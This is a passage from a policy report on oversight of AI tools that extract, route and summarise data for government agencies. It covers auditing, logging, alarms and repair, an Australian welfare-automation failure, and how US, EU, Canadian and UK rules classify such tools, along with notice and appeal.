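The size of an audit determines what it can detect. At the residual error rates from the start of this section, an audit of 3,000 finished records would find about four errors if officials are careful and about 11 if they are trusting. An audit of 300 would find about one or none in either case, so the agency could not tell whether its officials were careful or trusting.

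Someone also has to collect the errors that staff notice. VA's health service authorised two AI chat tools for use with patient information, but its AI leadership did not coordinate with the department's patient safety centre, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*.

#### Logs

A log should let staff trace any value back to its source and forward to wherever it went. For the invented letter, the entry for the new address might look like this.

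| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 14 Mill Road |
| Source | Scan 88213, page 1, line 3 |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, prompt version 12, time of the run |
| Checks | Address exists; second model agreed |
| Reviewer | Official 207, no change |
| Sent to | Payment system, letter system |

If the agency later learns that prompt version 12 sometimes picked the old address, one search of the log lists every address that version produced. Without the version number, staff would have to recheck every letter from the whole period. The log contains personal data, so the agency must also limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

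#### Alarms

Software can raise an alarm when the share of cases in a category changes suddenly. Suppose an agency sorts 25,000 letters a day and 12 per cent of them, or 3,000, are usually changes of address. For *n* letters and a usual share *p*, chance alone produces a typical daily variation, or standard deviation, of

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

which here is about 51 letters. A rise to 13 per cent, or 3,250 letters, is nearly five times that, so something has probably changed. It may be the model, or just the end of the university term, so software should compare each day with similar days in the past.

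Changes in small categories take longer to detect. If a scanner usually flags 50 letters a day from people at risk, the count typically varies by about seven, so a fall to 40 would not stand out. If the fall continues for 20 working days, the total drops from 1,000 to 800, more than six times the typical variation for that period. By then the scanner may have missed 200 people.

Such alarms cannot detect errors that cancel out. If the model sends 100 letters about rent to "Change of address" and 100 letters about changes of address to "Financial hardship", the total for each category stays the same.

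### Repair

When an agency finds a fault, it first has to stop the system from making more mistakes. The quickest way is often a rollback, a return to the last version that worked. A rollback requires the old prompt, settings and model. The supplier may have withdrawn the model, so the agency also needs a way to process cases by hand for a while.

A rollback leaves the existing errors in place. Staff have to find every affected record, correct it and its copies in other systems, reopen the decisions that relied on it and tell the people concerned. They should then run the full set of tests again.

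#### A failed repair in Australia

Australia's system for penalising unemployed people who miss appointments or job applications went wrong at almost all of these stages. It runs on fixed rules, not a language model. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel payments after repeated failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, which meant they had to consider each person's circumstances first. The computer system continued to cancel payments automatically, and 964 people lost their income support unlawfully, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

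The employment department and the agency that makes the payments both had quality checks, but the checks failed for the same reason. Staff at both agencies assumed that the automation matched the law. Testing whether the software followed its business rules could not reveal that the rules were out of date.

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related rule, which the department did not pause until late September 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped at the first warning, but concluded that it knew enough to act once it had draft legal advice in March 2024.

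In August and September 2023, the department released fixes for two faults that had kept 1,165 people in the system's penalty stage for too long. The fixes caused a third fault, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people before staff noticed it in February 2024.

The attempt to put things right for the 964 people also went badly. The department reviewed their cases one by one and began to pay compensation. In December 2025 the ombudsman found that its approach was not fair or reasonable, according to ACOSS (2025), the welfare organisation whose complaint had helped start the investigation. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report*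 (2026).

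## Which rules apply to a model that only prepares data

Most rules on government AI apply to systems that make or strongly influence decisions about people. A model that copies an address from an arrest record, puts a letter in a queue or summarizes an interview doesn't grant or refuse anything, so an agency can describe it as a clerical aid. But an official who relies on a wrong address, queue or summary may make the wrong decision. Lawmakers therefore have to settle whether such a model counts as part of the decision. Their answer determines whether the agency must test the model, monitor it and give people a way to challenge its mistakes.

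| Place | When the stricter rules apply | How a tool that prepares data can avoid them | Who classifies the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | Something other than the output justifies the decision | The agency |
| European Union | The tool's intended purpose is on a fixed list | It performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task | The supplier |
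| Canada (federal) | The tool assists or replaces an official's judgement | The department treats the task as administrative | The department |
| United Kingdom | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | An official takes a meaningful part in the decision | The body that decides |

### The United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for federal agencies. It is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies work. It defines AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's civil rights, safety or access to government services. The word "a" allows for a decision to have more than one principal basis.

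Agencies have to take seven minimum precautions with high-impact AI:

1. Test it before launch in a way that reflects real use, even if the supplier keeps the model secret.
2. Assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor it after launch for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use.
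4. Train the staff who act on its output.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements has to stop using the system or get a waiver. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

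An agency can also decide that a system is not high-impact. It must presume that some uses are high-impact, including deciding on benefits and, in law enforcement, identifying suspects or tracking people's locations. To rebut the presumption, an official sends written reasons to the agency's own chief AI officer, and the agency publishes a summary. OMB receives the reasons only if it requests them, and nobody has to renew the decision each year, so rebutting the presumption is easier than keeping a waiver. The Federation of American Scientists describes the memorandum as more flexible and agency-driven than the 2024 rules it replaced.

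Under a footnote that applies directly to data paths, AI can be part of a decision process in a category presumed to be high-impact without being high-impact itself, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

#### How DHS classified ELITE and the tip sorter

DHS presumed that ELITE, ICE's address tool, was high-impact and then determined that it was not. DHS gives three reasons: the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", officers validate them before acting, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

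The limited output is a weak reason, because even a short address determines where officers go. The officers' validation is not enough either, because the memorandum does not exempt systems that have human oversight. The full investigation is the best of the three reasons. If officers confirm an address from a recent lease or by watching the building, that evidence justifies the visit, and the extracted address was only a starting point. But DHS does not appear to have published anything showing how often officers do this.

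More recent federal guidance would make DHS's reasons harder to defend. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) interprets "principal basis" for hiring. Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, and consulted OMB on the interpretation. In Kupor's view, a tool that extracts and summarises an applicant's documents is usually not high-impact if an official reviews the documents independently and justifies the decision from them. If officials merely ratify the output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. The agency's records have to show that the official's own judgement supplied the justification, and an assertion that someone validates the output is not enough.

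The guidance covers only hiring and does not bind DHS on ELITE. For an agency to get the lighter classification, the official still has to review the entire application.

DHS labels the tool that sorts tips from the public "not high-impact" but publishes no reason. The label implies that DHS never presumed the tool to be high-impact, so it had no presumption to rebut. This classification is easier to defend than ELITE's because analysts investigate each tip before they refer it to an office. It is harder to defend for urgent tips, because a wrong category can delay them.

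DHS rebutted the presumption for 49 of its 238 uses of AI, almost as many as the 55 it classed as high-impact, according to Hendrix. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the department's risk categories were "jarring to see". FedScoop reported that in July 2026 DHS raised only one use, an airport security tool, to high-impact. ELITE and the tip sorter therefore presumably kept their classifications.

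#### Compliance since April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the precautions in place or stop using the system. Around that date, a reporter contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that their progress varied widely. VA had filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

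Some agencies changed the classification instead. The Environmental Protection Agency stopped classifying a records management system as high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two office assistants. These changes may well be correct, since neither kind of tool obviously decides anything about a person. Waivers were rare, and one of the few, at the Department of Energy, was for a document search tool that the department did not classify as high-impact.

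DHS posted its update about three months late. FedScoop found that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards but had lowered the risk level of a border identity tool without explanation and deleted its earlier description of the tool's risks. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to the pilot stage, which exempts it from the minimum precautions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that when DHS lowers a system's risk level, "the file gets thinner". Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

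Auditors have found problems at other agencies. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses of AI, but its inspector general later called for better classification. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports that the tax agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses. Even a complete inventory shows only that an agency reports having done the required work, because the compliance fields do not contain the test results.

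### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including public benefits, emergency services, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

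The Act's introduction gives examples of narrow procedural tasks, including a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data" and one that sorts incoming documents into categories. These are close to the definitions of extraction and routing, so on a first reading, the Act exempts much of the work that language models do in data paths.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow this exemption. The draft sets four main limits:

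- **Judgements.** A system that scores documents, ranks them or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task.
- **Human involvement.** Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.
- **Split systems.** If several AI systems together influence decisions about individuals, they count as one system. A supplier cannot avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts.
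- **Profiling.** A listed system is always high-risk if it evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or movements.

The limit on split systems could matter most for data paths. Under the draft, a preparatory function keeps its exemption only if it is truly separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Almost every extraction model in a data path feeds something that influences a case, so a strict reading would exempt few of them, but the draft's own examples are less strict.

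#### Examples from the draft

| Area | High-risk | Exempt or not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Flagging applications with possible irregularities, even if a person then investigates | Summarising medical reports that the case handler must also review |
| Public benefits | Answering a case handler's legal questions about one application | Answering factual questions, such as the applicant's age |
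| Emergency calls | Listening for signs of a life-threatening emergency to help classify the call | Transcribing a poor-quality call and picking out keywords |
| Asylum and visas | Pointing out discrepancies that affect an applicant's credibility | Highlighting word-for-word differences between two statements |
| Asylum and visas | Summarising an interview and linking it to the legal criteria | Producing a neutral summary of the interview |

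In these examples, a system usually becomes high-risk when it interprets facts. This rule is workable, but it does not match the risk of harm very well. An applicant could lose a pension because a chatbot gave the case handler the wrong age, just as they could if it gave bad legal advice.

Some of the benefits examples also seem to bring back human review as a reason for exemption. The medical summaries are exempt partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. A tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary. The European Commission could reply that review in these examples only confirms the tool's minor role. But the fact that case handlers are required or able to check is not evidence that they do.

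In the asylum example, a summary tool loses the exemption if it introduces elements that the applicant never mentioned, which is what a language model does when it hallucinates. Yet a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and no supplier intends its tool to invent facts. The draft doesn't specify what error rate, if any, would make a neutral summariser high-risk. The example also doesn't mention omissions, although a file-sorting tool in the same list is exempt only if it leaves nothing out, a standard that no summary could meet.

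A tool like ELITE might not be on the list. Its confidence score for a person's address could count as profiling, because the definition covers predictions about someone's location. But the law enforcement entry on profiling concerns criminal offences, and deportation is often an administrative matter. None of the migration entries clearly covers finding an address. The list is exhaustive, so a use isn't covered just because it is dangerous.

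#### Self-assessment and dates

Suppliers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They have to record which condition applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone, then register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule suppliers, and can fine those that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

None of this applies yet to the high-risk systems on the list. The Council, which represents the member states, approved changes to the Act in June 2026, according to *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates.

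| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, not deferred |
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 |

The European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act*, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Act as passed in 2024 set a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use when the high-risk rules begin.

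The European Commission published the draft guidelines for public comment on 19 May 2026 and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. The examples may still change, and suppliers have about a year left to classify their systems.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

As written, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, so it can apply to a tool that isn't a principal basis for the decision. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

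The immigration department counts summaries as administrative work, which would put them outside the directive. The department could argue that a summary only helps an officer find the right page. But if an officer reads a summary to understand the application, the summary seems to assist the officer's judgement.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, special data protection safeguards apply to a significant decision if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The organisation must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinions, which are often central to an asylum claim.

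The Act leaves "meaningful" largely open, and ministers can define it further by regulation. European data protection authorities issued guidance on a similar test in 2018, when the UK was still in the EU. Under that guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who reads the full asylum transcript would probably meet that standard, but one who relies on the summary might not, because the summary is only part of the data. The same tool could therefore fall under different rules in different cases, depending on what the caseworker read, and the Home Office would need to record this to know which rules applied.

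### Should clerical tools have lighter rules?

The main argument for lighter rules is that requirements should be proportionate to risk. Agencies use AI to index archives, convert scans and remove duplicates, and most mistakes in this work do little harm. An impact assessment for each tool would take up staff who could be testing the dangerous ones, and agencies might fill the assessments with standard phrases that nobody reads. Without the tool, a clerk would often do the same work and also make mistakes, but no impact assessment would be required. If strict rules keep an agency on slow manual work, people wait longer for their benefits. An official remains legally responsible for the decision whether a clerk or a model prepares the data.

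The argument against exempting tools that only prepare data is that officials cannot weigh a fact the model left out, and will often make a wrong decision when the model gets a fact wrong. Suppose a tool extracts the income from 500,000 benefit applications and gets 1 per cent wrong, and officials catch half of those errors. Officials still make every decision, but they base 2,500 of them on the wrong income. Under EU law, an eligibility model that wrongly refused 2,500 people would be high-risk, while an extraction tool that led to the same refusals could be exempt.

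Lighter rules also depend on human review that agencies promise but may not be able to afford. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the reviewers leave, the exemption is no longer justified, but the classification stays in place until someone revisits it.

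Both arguments are right about different tools, but the type of task is a poor way to tell those tools apart. Extraction, for example, can fill in either an archive tag or the address for a raid. A better test is what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. Kupor's approach is close to this test because it depends on what actually justifies the decision.

An agency could also measure the effect by planting errors in copies of closed cases, such as a changed address, date or summary, and seeing how often officials' decisions change. If the decisions rarely change, the agency has good evidence for the lighter classification. If they often change, the tool influences outcomes whatever its label, and it would need at least testing on real documents, a log and random audits. These measures cost much less than the full set of high-risk duties and address the errors such tools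 make.

### Notice and appeal

A person who doesn't know that a model prepared their file has little reason to look for the model's mistakes. None of the seven US precautions requires an agency to tell people that it used AI. The 2024 memorandum did require this when AI contributed to a decision against someone. The current memorandum provides for human review and appeal only for high-impact AI, and Vought states in a footnote that it creates no rights for the public. Someone harmed by an address from ELITE therefore couldn't sue under the memorandum, even if DHS had misclassified the tool. They would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional limits on searches.

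In the EU, organisations that use a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions will have to inform the people concerned, who can ask for an explanation. These duties do not cover exempt systems. The public also cannot find every exempt system in the database, because only authorities can see the entries for law enforcement, migration and asylum. An asylum seeker might never learn that a model summarised their interview.

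Courts have begun to rule on preparatory outputs and have reached different results. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only prepared information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, because people could otherwise lose legal protection when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier that gives an agency a score or a risk label. It is less clear that the ruling would cover a copied address or a summary, which doesn't predict anything about a person.

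Canada's Federal Court took another approach in Haghshenas v Canada, also in 2023. The applicant objected to officers' use of the Chinook software. The court accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision. It held that the decision had to be reasonable on the record, whether or not the department had used AI.

This approach helps applicants such as Kémy Adé because they don't have to prove what the software did. But they can challenge a wrong fact only if the refusal letter or the officer's notes state it. In the UK, a refused asylum seeker can usually appeal to a tribunal that considers the facts afresh. The tribunal may correct an error caused by a bad summary without anyone discovering that the summary existed, and the Home Office would then learn nothing about the tool.

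An appeal also takes time, during which a person may have no income or may face removal from the country. It does not help people who were never part of the case. If a wrong address leads officers to force their way into someone's home, the residents have no decision to appeal, so the safeguards for enforcement tools have to work before anyone acts.
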